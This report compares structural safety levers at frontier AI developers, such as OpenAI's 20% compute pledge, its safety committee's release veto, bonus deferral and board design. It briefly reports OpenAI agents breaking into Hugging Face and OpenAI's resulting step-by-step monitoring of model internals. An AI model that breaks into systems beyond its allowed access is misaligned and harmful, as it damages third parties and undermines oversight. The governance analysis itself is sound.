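# Comparing structural levers for safety at frontier AI developers

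## What structural levers are and how they can be compared

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the safety risk comes from three of their decisions. The first is whether to start a training run, which commits a great deal of computing power ("compute") to producing a new model. The second is whether to let their own staff use the model for writing code or for further AI research (internal deployment). The third is whether to release the model to customers, and with what restrictions. In each case, the benefit of going ahead is soon and visible to everyone in the company, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on other people.

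Most of these companies have written down how they intend to decide. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They undertook to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, to set thresholds above which a risk counts as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compared these documents. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds safeguards on deployment in twelve, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)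 in eleven, and capability thresholds in nine.

The question of who decides gets less attention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, concludes that the frameworks of the leading American developers sometimes lack clear decision authority, and that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. A threshold's effectiveness depends on the person who has to act on it, and that person's manager, budget and bonus can influence the decision. A structural lever is a change to a developer's formal allocation of money, authority, pay or control that is meant to make its decisions safer.

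### The five levers

- Protected budgets and compute. The company sets aside money, or a stated fraction of its computing power, for safety work, and other teams cannot draw on it even when they run short. The reserved fraction of compute is a protected compute share.
- Release vetoes. Someone other than the product's owner has the formal power to block or delay a model's release. A committee that only advises a chief executive does not have a veto in this sense.
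- Pay tied to risk outcomes. The company pays part of a bonus years late (deferral), cancels it before payment if something goes wrong (malus), or recovers it afterwards (clawback).
- Board composition. The company changes who appoints the directors, or what the directors must weigh. In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholder returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who appoint a majority of its directors.
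- Separation of research from revenue. Researchers do not report to the people responsible for sales, and do not depend on them for budget or pay.

Structural levers are a small part of what a developer can do about risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts mitigations into 23 subcategories, most of them about things like testing, security and disclosure. Two of its governance subcategories are close to structural levers: board structure and oversight, and "conflict of interest protections", which cover arrangements that let leaders put safety ahead of profit in critical situations.

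### Why structure might matter

A company can sincerely want two things and still get only one of them because of how it pays people. The standard economic treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), considers an employer (the principal) who hires a worker (the agent) for several tasks but can't measure all of them. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression.

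In the simplest version the worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer sees a noisy signal, *x* = *t*₁ + noise, and pays α*x* + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. Effort costs the worker *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and brings the employer *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

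Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the signal. The *C* terms with double subscripts describe how the cost of effort rises; *C*₁₂ is positive when time spent on one task makes the other more of a burden. The subtraction in the numerator means that, when the tasks compete for the same hours, the bonus on the measured task should be lower the more valuable the unmeasured task is. The employer cannot reward the unmeasured task directly, so it can only reduce the bonus that draws effort away from it.

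The paper's first proposition covers the extreme case. If effort moves freely between the tasks and the job is worthless when the unmeasured task gets no attention, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The worker still works because the model assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work and, within that amount, divide their time as the employer asks.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A product lead at an AI developer willingly works 10 units a week, and working beyond that is a burden equivalent to losing (total − 10)²/2 in pay. The value to the company is shipping effort times safety effort. When the lead is on a fixed salary, the company asks for 5 units of each and gets 5 × 5 = 25. The company then adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of shipping. The lead now works 12 units, the point at which the burden of one more unit equals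 the bonus, and spends all 12 on shipping. The lead is working more than before, but the value to the company falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

That result is extreme because this lead has no personal preference about safety. If the lead kept 2 units of effort on safety out of professional pride, the company would get 10 × 2 = 20, still worse than with the salary. If the lead kept 4 units there, the company would get 8 × 4 = 32, and the bonus would be better than the salary. So the model doesn't show that bonuses are bad in general. How much damage they do depends on how far the people concerned shift their effort, which is an empirical question.

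Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to remedies other than changing the bonus. An employer can restrict the competing activity instead of relying on rewards. It can also use job design, putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and attaching strong rewards only to the first. Four of the five levers fit this scheme fairly well. Deferral, malus and clawback weaken the immediate reward for shipping and tie some of it to later evidence of harm. A protected compute share is a restriction, since product teams cannot use the safety allocation for product work. Separating research from revenue is job design. A veto is too, but it also gives the person in the safety job control over a step that the shipping job needs.

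Board composition doesn't fit the model, which takes the employer's aims as given. People who want to change the board suspect that the employer puts too little weight on safety. If they are right, weaker bonuses could backfire, because managers on fixed salaries would follow the employer's preferences more closely.

It is unclear how far the model applies to AI companies. Its supporting evidence comes from ordinary businesses. When the paper appeared, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Company-owned outlets were otherwise very similar, but their managers typically had no explicit incentive pay. This difference is consistent with the chains protecting the long-run value of their own outlets, which is hard to measure, but it could have other explanations.

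Safety is also partly measured, since developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Better tests would weaken the case for muted rewards, but once pay depends on a test, people have a reason to game it. The paper mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to the statewide tests to raise her own rating.

### Five tests and a rough formula

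A lever binds when it changes a decision the company would otherwise have made. Levers can be compared first by how much safer the company becomes when they bind. Blocking the release of a dangerous model could matter a great deal, while requiring an extra signature on a form probably would not.

The second test is how likely the lever is to hold when a developer has strong commercial reasons to ignore it. A veto over model releases is best judged by whether the developer honours it when customers are waiting for the model and a competitor has just matched it, because any company will honour a veto over a model that nobody wanted to ship.

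The third point of comparison is how easily people can work around a lever by meeting a safety rule's wording while escaping its effect. For instance, if the veto covers "new models", a product team may be able to present a large change as an update to an old one.

The fourth test is whether an outsider, such as an investor, regulator or journalist, could tell that the lever still operates, which depends partly on audit and disclosure laws. The fifth is how long the lever takes to work. A veto can work on the day the company grants it, but deferred pay takes years to build up before there is anything to cancel, and a new way of appointing directors changes little until board seats become vacant.

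The first three tests combine into a rough formula:

expected effect = chance it binds × effect when binding × share not bypassed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release veto would remove 40% of the risk from a company's releases whenever it binds, that management lets it stand in half of the cases where doing so is expensive, and that 70% of the risk passes through launches the veto covers. The expected reduction in risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14%. A lever that would remove only 20% of the risk, but always binds and can't be bypassed, achieves the full 20%, so a lever that looks weaker can easily reduce risk more.

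Multiplying the scores is better than averaging them in one respect: a very low score pulls the whole result down. This is appropriate because a lever that never binds is worth nothing, however hard it is to evade. *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranks research topics in AI reliability and security, also multiplies, scoring a topic's promise as its importance times its tractability, with a maximum of 25.

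The formula has serious limits. Nobody has measured any of its three terms for an AI developer, and the terms are not independent. A product team has the most reason to look for a way around a veto when the veto works against its interests. If only half of the risk passed through the veto in those cases, rather than 70%, the score in the example would fall from 0.14 to 0.10. An average also gives every failure the same weight, so a lever that worked on every routine release but failed on the one catastrophic model would still score well. The formula leaves out visibility and time, and it scores each lever separately, although one lever may make another more effective.

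### What experts have recommended

One substitute for measurement is to ask people who know the field. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to give their views on 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, a response rate of 55.4%. About half worked at AI companies. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the items closest to the levers, with some others for comparison:

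| Practice | Mean rating | Agree, somewhat or strongly | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 51 |
| Third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 98.0% | 51 |
| Significant fraction of staff on safety | 1.69 | 96.1% | 51 |
| Pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 92.2% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | 81.1% | 37 |
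| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | 78.9% | 38 |
| Third-party audits of governance | 1.34 | 86.5% | 37 |
| Internal audit team reporting to the board | 1.29 | 86.3% | 51 |
| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 0.97 | 77.8% | 36 |

The experts supported nearly all 50 items, with average agreement of 85.2%. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording helped, since it is easier to endorse having a chief risk officer than to endorse a particular one with specific powers. The experts rated assessing and auditing models clearly higher than changing the company's structure, but the differences among the structural items are too small to rank them. For example, the board risk committee is rated only 0.10 higher than internal audit, and the standard errors of the two ratings are 0.18 and 0.13.

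More importantly, the survey hardly covers the five levers. No statement concerns executive pay, reserved compute or keeping research away from revenue, and the statement about boards covers a committee, not who appoints the directors. When asked what was missing, several respondents mentioned the need to balance profit against benefit to society, and one suggested controls that would stop any single person or group from deploying a system that governance bodies had found potentially harmful. Respondents were also asked whether companies should adopt a practice, not how much good it would do, so their ratings cannot be used to estimate any term in the formula.

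Later exercises have addressed different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, ranks risks rather than company practices. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the experts took part in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. They judged how severe and how probable each of 24 categories of risk was, which sectors were exposed, and who bore responsibility.

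Two others grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks. The median score on risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Eight of the twelve scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit, although large majorities of surveyed experts had endorsed both two and a half years earlier. The scores cover what companies had published, so some companies may have had arrangements they did not describe.

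In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, while the other five companies received a D− or an F. The recommendations are more useful here than the grades because some of them propose specific levers. One is to end OpenAI leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and another is for OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, a subject that ranked near the bottom in the 2023 survey. The pool of experts is small, though. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered that survey.

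### The evidence problem

Comparisons of structural levers rely heavily on opinion because there are so few companies to observe. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names eleven companies with a published safety framework and seven that had signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published one. Only a handful of the eleven train models at the frontier. They are too few, and differ too much in size, funding, age and leadership, for a statistical comparison of structures to be feasible.

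Companies also weren't assigned their structures at random. Anthropic has the best governance and overall grades in the 2026 index, but its unusual board arrangements may not be the reason. Founders who already cared about safety would be more likely to choose such arrangements, and might have run a cautious company without them. The governance grade is also one of the six that make up the overall grade, which accounts for some of the match between the two. Comparing one company before and after a structural change is somewhat more informative, but companies tend to reorganise when other things are changing too.

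Comparisons also depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and a questionnaire, and acknowledges that it could not independently verify company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Four of the nine companies did not return the questionnaire, including xAI, which had answered in the past. A company is also more likely to announce a new safety committee than to report the first time an executive overruled it. The public record therefore probably makes levers look stronger than they are, especially on the second test, which is whether they constrain a company when compliance would hurt its interests.

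## Reserved computing power: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A reserved share of computing power is the easiest lever to quantify. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), led the team. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem in four years and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it.

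The plan required a lot of compute. The team hoped to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it at very large scale. The team also planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its techniques detected them.

Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can request extra graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models), known as "flex" compute. Leadership routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. According to the same people, vice-president of research Bob McGrew relayed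 the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them.

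Most of this evidence is anonymous, and people whose team has just lost its leaders may not describe its treatment neutrally. But Leike made the central complaint under his own name, and five of Kahn's sources backed his account. The five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes secret memos that Sutskever sent to three fellow directors that autumn as he built up to the vote. Another source disagreed about the timing, saying that the shortage had existed from the start. The reserve depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues if the five are right, and never worked if the other source is.

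In the summer of 2024, OpenAI wrote to US senators who had asked whether it would honour the pledge. It said that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period, that this had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding the commitment. The 2023 announcement supports part of this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But in that announcement OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than AI safety. It described the new effort as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet some of the pledge by continuing it.

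### The denominator

One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could be read to include future purchases as well as existing ones.

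The choice between these readings matters a lot when compute is growing quickly. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could deliver 100 units a year, and the company's yearly compute then triples every year. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions. The table gives the safety share of each year's compute under three readings.

| Year | Company's compute | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20% of current compute |
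| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Safety total, in units | | 20 | 80 | 800 |

Under the least generous reading, safety work gets 20 of the 4,000 units of compute that the company uses over the four years, or 0.5%. Its annual share shrinks less if compute grows more slowly, but even if compute only doubles each year, that share falls from 5% to about 0.6% in the fourth year. The most generous reading gives safety researchers 40 times as much compute over the four years as the least generous one.

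The company could keep its promise by delivering all 20 units in the fourth year, which would take 0.7% of that year's compute, so nobody can show a literal breach of the four-year promise before July 2027. Waiting could be justified, because the plan was to build an automated researcher first and use most of the compute afterwards. But the team was asking for more chips in the meantime, which weakens that argument.

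The word "secured" adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers mostly rent capacity from other companies. A company might also count capacity it has contracted for but not yet received. Because the pledge was tied to OpenAI's 2023 holdings, it also covered a shrinking share of the company's compute as that total grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so its compute was growing faster than a world total that was itself growing.

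### Who hands out the chips

Even with the right denominator, the pledge would not have been enough, because someone still has to assign researchers particular chips for particular days. At OpenAI, the safety team had to ask senior executives for those chips.

There are at least three ways to write a compute reserve, and they give a safety team quite different powers:

- **A fixed stock.** The company sets aside a stated quantity of compute. This is easy to plan around, but as the table shows, it shrinks relative to everything else in a growing company.
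- **A share of current compute.** The company recalculates the safety allocation as its total grows. This solves the dilution problem, but a company can hit a quarterly average by handing over chips in quiet weeks and withholding them before a launch.
- **A right of first call.** Safety jobs go to the front of the queue, up to an agreed limit, and other teams may borrow the chips only while the safety team doesn't need them. This settles the timing and avoids leaving expensive chips idle. Its weakness is that the limit may be too low.

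A company can reserve a share of its current compute for safety work and give the safety team first call on it, so that the team can use it when it wants to. OpenAI's pledge stated a fraction but seems to have given the team no allocation rights, so it wasn't a protected compute share.

Executives might keep deciding against the safety team even if they cared about its work. If a product team needs ten more units to launch on time, refusing has visible consequences, such as a missed date, lost sales or a competitor's head start. Refusing the safety team delays an experiment whose value nobody can state confidently. The experiment could in principle run next quarter, but there is another launch then too. Each refusal may be defensible on its own, but together they leave the safety team with very little computing power. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes this problem, and a reserve helps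 only if executives no longer make the decision.

OpenAI's system looked similar in early 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were often refused or given too little compute to validate their research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was turning away from research and said that long-term, foundational research used most of its compute. Both claims could be true, because OpenAI could devote most of its compute to research and still refuse many researchers. The dispute wasn't specifically about safety teams, but it shows that the total compute for a category of work is a poor guide to who can get chips.

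OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model with potentially dangerous hacking abilities, also gives some evidence of where chips go when a safety rule frees them. In August 2026 the company moved Astra into higher-security environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation for other classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysed workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The data show compute by model, not by purpose, so some of the freed chips may have gone to safety research. But restricting one model doesn't by itself reserve anything for safety, because the freed chips go to whichever work has priority in the allocation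 process.

### Shares and staffing in 2026

Anthropic gave the most specific recent figure, reporting that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D). For R&D that AI agents carried out, the safety share was about 12%. The 6% figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and its safety category included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that developers should publish.

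The 6% is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute, not of all the compute it uses. If R&D took half of a company's compute and customers the other half, 6% of R&D compute would be 3% of the total. A one-week sample also depends on what else is running that week. If safety work used 6 units out of 100 and the company added 100 units for a new training run, the share would drop to 3% even though safety work still used 6 units.

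On the other hand, Anthropic's counting rule lowers the figure. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* explains that the company counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean little effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The figure covers only July and doesn't commit Anthropic to using the same share again.

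A newer 20% figure from OpenAI is unrelated to its pledge. After its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models. OpenAI says detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to investigators that use more compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use when running. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute those models use. If it were a tenth, the monitoring would use about 2% of the total.

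According to The Deep View, Altman told the reporter Alex Heath that OpenAI had also redirected a significant amount of compute and researchers to alignment and monitoring. "Significant amount" is vague, which makes the shift difficult to compare with either the 2023 pledge or Anthropic's 6%.

In August 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company said at the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Unlike new hiring, moving an engineer from training to safety also shrinks the training staff. Such moves are also quite hard to fake, since colleagues notice when a team leader leaves. But the reported numbers come without a total headcount and mix security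 with alignment, and the managers who moved these people can move them back.

Money is even harder to trace. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors in its planned share sale. The draft calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says the company must divide limited funds between compute, talent and safety, but gives no figure for safety spending.

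### The one-third proposal

In *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a much larger commitment of a third of AI R&D budgets to safety. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this is a share of current spending, so growth doesn't erode it. It also applies to the whole budget, so a company could count salaries as well as chips toward it.

The gap between the proposal and current practice looks large, although the only available comparison is loose. A company that started at Anthropic's 6% and raised safety to a third of its R&D compute without buying more would have to multiply its safety compute by about 5.6 and cut compute for all other R&D by 29%. A company that did this alone would expect to lose ground to its competitors. If all of them did it, their relative positions would change much less, so the proposal is more plausible as an industry-wide rule than as one firm's voluntary pledge.

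There's no obvious reason why the right share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The useful amount depends on how many good experiments are waiting for resources, which probably varies by company and year. A sudden jump from 6% to 33% could easily provide more money than the available people could use well. The team of about 25 at OpenAI was clearly short of compute, but this doesn't show it could have spent a third of the company's R&D budget productively. A gradual increase with allocation rights attached seems better supported than an immediate move to one third. The case for a high number is stronger if current shares are far too low and any figure the company accepts will shrink in negotiation.

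### Relabelling and results

A company under pressure to reach a safety compute target can reach it by changing what it counts as safety work. This is a serious problem because much of that work also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer in some respects and a better product. Suppose a company uses 6% of its R&D compute for work that is plainly about safety and 10% for work that serves both purposes. It can truthfully report a safety share of 6% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the second category.

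OpenAI's emphasis shifted in May 2024, when Altman and company president Greg Brockman replied to Leike by describing an approach built around testing models under development, with less weight on theoretical work for much more powerful future systems. Such testing is safety work, but a company preparing a launch has its own reasons to do it, so a reserve used mostly for these tests may add little to what the company would have done anyway. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 raises a similar question, because it protects the public but is also a running cost of using models that might break into other people's computers.

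It is best to fix the counting rule before anyone has a target to hit. Anthropic's practice of counting evenly mixed work as capability is a reasonable start because it removes the easiest way to inflate the safety figure. A stricter rule would count only work the company wouldn't have done without the reserve. That is closer to what matters but much harder to establish, and someone outside the company would have to check it, along with the compute records. Neither rule settles every case, but either would allow comparisons from one year to the next, as long as the company keeps the same definition.

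A different objection is that compute is an input, while the goal is safer models. A team can waste chips, and a share target may encourage this by favouring large experiments over smaller ones that would teach the team more. This is a good reason not to judge a safety programme by its compute share, but a weaker reason to have no reserve, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for restrictions applies when results are hard to measure. Kahn's sources said the compute shortage held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

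It is much less clear how much a working reserve would reduce risk. With the reserved compute, researchers might find a way to make a dangerous model safe, which would reduce risk substantially. But they might find only that the model is dangerous, and a compute budget gives them no power to stop its release.

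## The power to block a release: OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has given several bodies the power to stop a release. It shared an early one, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft. The board's job was to review new models before launch. Its record came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that a version of GPT-4 had reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted people to follow safety processes reliably before more powerful models arrived.

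Microsoft had the model and a product to put it in, so the missing approval did not physically prevent a launch. A veto is much stronger if a launch can't go ahead without the reviewers, for instance because the system that makes a model available to customers requires their sign-off.

The trial also covered GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about its launch when he cited the legal department, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, an expert witness, said no board could accept such conduct if the lawyer's account was true. All of this came from Musk's side of the case. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that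 in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be right, since a week may be enough to run a fixed list of tests but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

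OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in the same month as that launch. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* reported that Altman led it with members of the board and that its job was to make recommendations. The executive with the strongest reasons to launch was therefore helping to run the body meant to check launches. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman left the committee.

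### From test results to launch

The current procedure comes mostly from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework:

1. Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.
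2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*.
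4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision and can intervene.

Everyone later in the process depends on what the evaluators find, but the evaluators' place in the company is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team remains.

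It is also unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to launch a model or can launch it unless the committee steps in to halt it. The framework gives the committee "oversight" of leadership's decisions, which sounds more like a power to halt. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over releases.

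OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) leaves even more open. It says that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" seems to let OpenAI choose which cases go to either body.

### What the 2025 agreements added

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for the commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

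Under both, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is valuable because the thresholds are narrow. The Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The California memorandum also provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained which actions count as "safety and security".

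Committee members owe their duties to the foundation, the public and the foundation's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When the company's own directors deal with safety and security, they too must consider only this mission, and may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders. This is stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. But the clause names the company's board and the committee, not the company's executives, so it is unclear whether the clause governs a release decision that Altman, who is also a director, makes as chief executive.

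The agreements entitle the committee's chair to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive everything the directors regularly receive, plus any additional material they get on safety and security. This clause doesn't entitle the chair to hear about a problem if management doesn't tell the directors about it. The foundation can separately ask for access to the company's staff, research and models, but somebody has to know what to ask for.

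California's agreement is fairly hard to undo, since it ends only if both sides consent in writing. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission. But completely removing the committee's power to halt releases would contradict the memorandum, and the state could challenge that in court.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain still objected to the restructuring but considered it substantially better than OpenAI's original proposal.

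### Two known delays

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or data before final review had ended up delaying a model. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the trial transcript.

Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that at least some launches wait for the committee. But the quoted testimony does not specify which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. There is no publicly documented case of the committee stopping a release for good, or overruling a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is not known to be such a case. The company's head of safety systems explained that decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI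 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions no role for the committee.

The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee. It could also mean that the delays were short and did little harm to the business, or that the committee made formal requests only when it expected management to agree. A long delay to an important model while a competitor was gaining customers would distinguish these explanations, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether either of the two delays was like that. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing how many models the committee reviews each year, how many it delays and for how long.

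### Four conditions for a veto

A veto works only if its holder learns of the danger before the launch, can judge the evidence, can say no without losing the position, and has authority over the decision that creates the risk. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

OpenAI's directors have previously learned of launches too late. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Kolter's right to attend board meetings makes another surprise on that scale less likely. It helps less when a worrying result isn't shared outside a technical team. If evaluators sent their findings to the committee and the chief executive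 at the same time, management could not filter them first.

The committee has technical expertise. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, and in September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on training models from human feedback. Lack of time is probably a bigger problem. All the members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Two experts can ask good questions about a safety report, but they can't rerun the tests behind it, so without their own staff they depend on the people whose work they are checking.

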